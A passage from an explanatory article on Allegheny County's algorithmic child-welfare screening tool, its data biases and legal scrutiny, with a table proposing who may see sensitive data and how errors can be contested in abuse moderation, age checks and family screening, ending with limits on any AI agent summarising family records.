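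The records may still be unfair even if the gap is narrower. A family that pays for private drug treatment leaves fewer records in county databases than one that uses a public clinic. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that tools like Allegheny's incorporate the heavy surveillance of some families. The county removed public-assistance data from the tool's second version in November 2018 but still uses jail and court records. In 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against disabled parents.

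On its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services presents the tool as part of current practice. Rittenhouse and colleagues name the third version, introduced in July 2019, as the latest. Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022.

### Who should see the data, and who should decide

The three uses need different safeguards because their errors do different harm. A suitable division might look like this:

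| | Online abuse | Age checks | Family screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | Trained moderators, NCMEC analysts and police | The checking company, for a few days | Call screeners and supervisors |
| Software may act alone to | Block copies of known images and rank reports | Switch on reversible teen settings | Calculate a score |
| A trained person must | Confirm new material and accusations of grooming | Settle appeals that software can't | Decide whether to investigate |
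| Urgent danger | Contact police at once | Offer help whatever the user's age | Send someone whatever the score |
| Way to contest an error | A second reviewer who considers context | A choice of selfie, document or human review | Access to the records and a chance to correct them |

Parents currently have the least ability to contest an error. Allegheny County doesn't tell families their scores, so a mother can dispute an investigator's findings but not the score that helped prompt the investigation. After the investigation, the county could show her which records the model used, and she might find another person's conviction wrongly included. The county would have to withhold the caller's name and anything a child had said in confidence, because an abusive parent could use either to punish the caller or the child.

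Children also need their own way to challenge decisions about them. A 16-year-old whom a platform mistakes for 14 may have no passport or driving licence as proof of age, so the platform should accept confirmation from a school or doctor. A child in a welfare case may need to speak to someone not chosen by her parents or the agency.

If the county let an AI agent summarise a family's history for the screener, the agent should be able to read only the records of the people in that referral, and should not be able to close a call. The screener should also keep her own access to the original records. In Allegheny, staff with that access noticed dangers the software had missed. An agent's summary based on the same faulty data would probably have hidden them.
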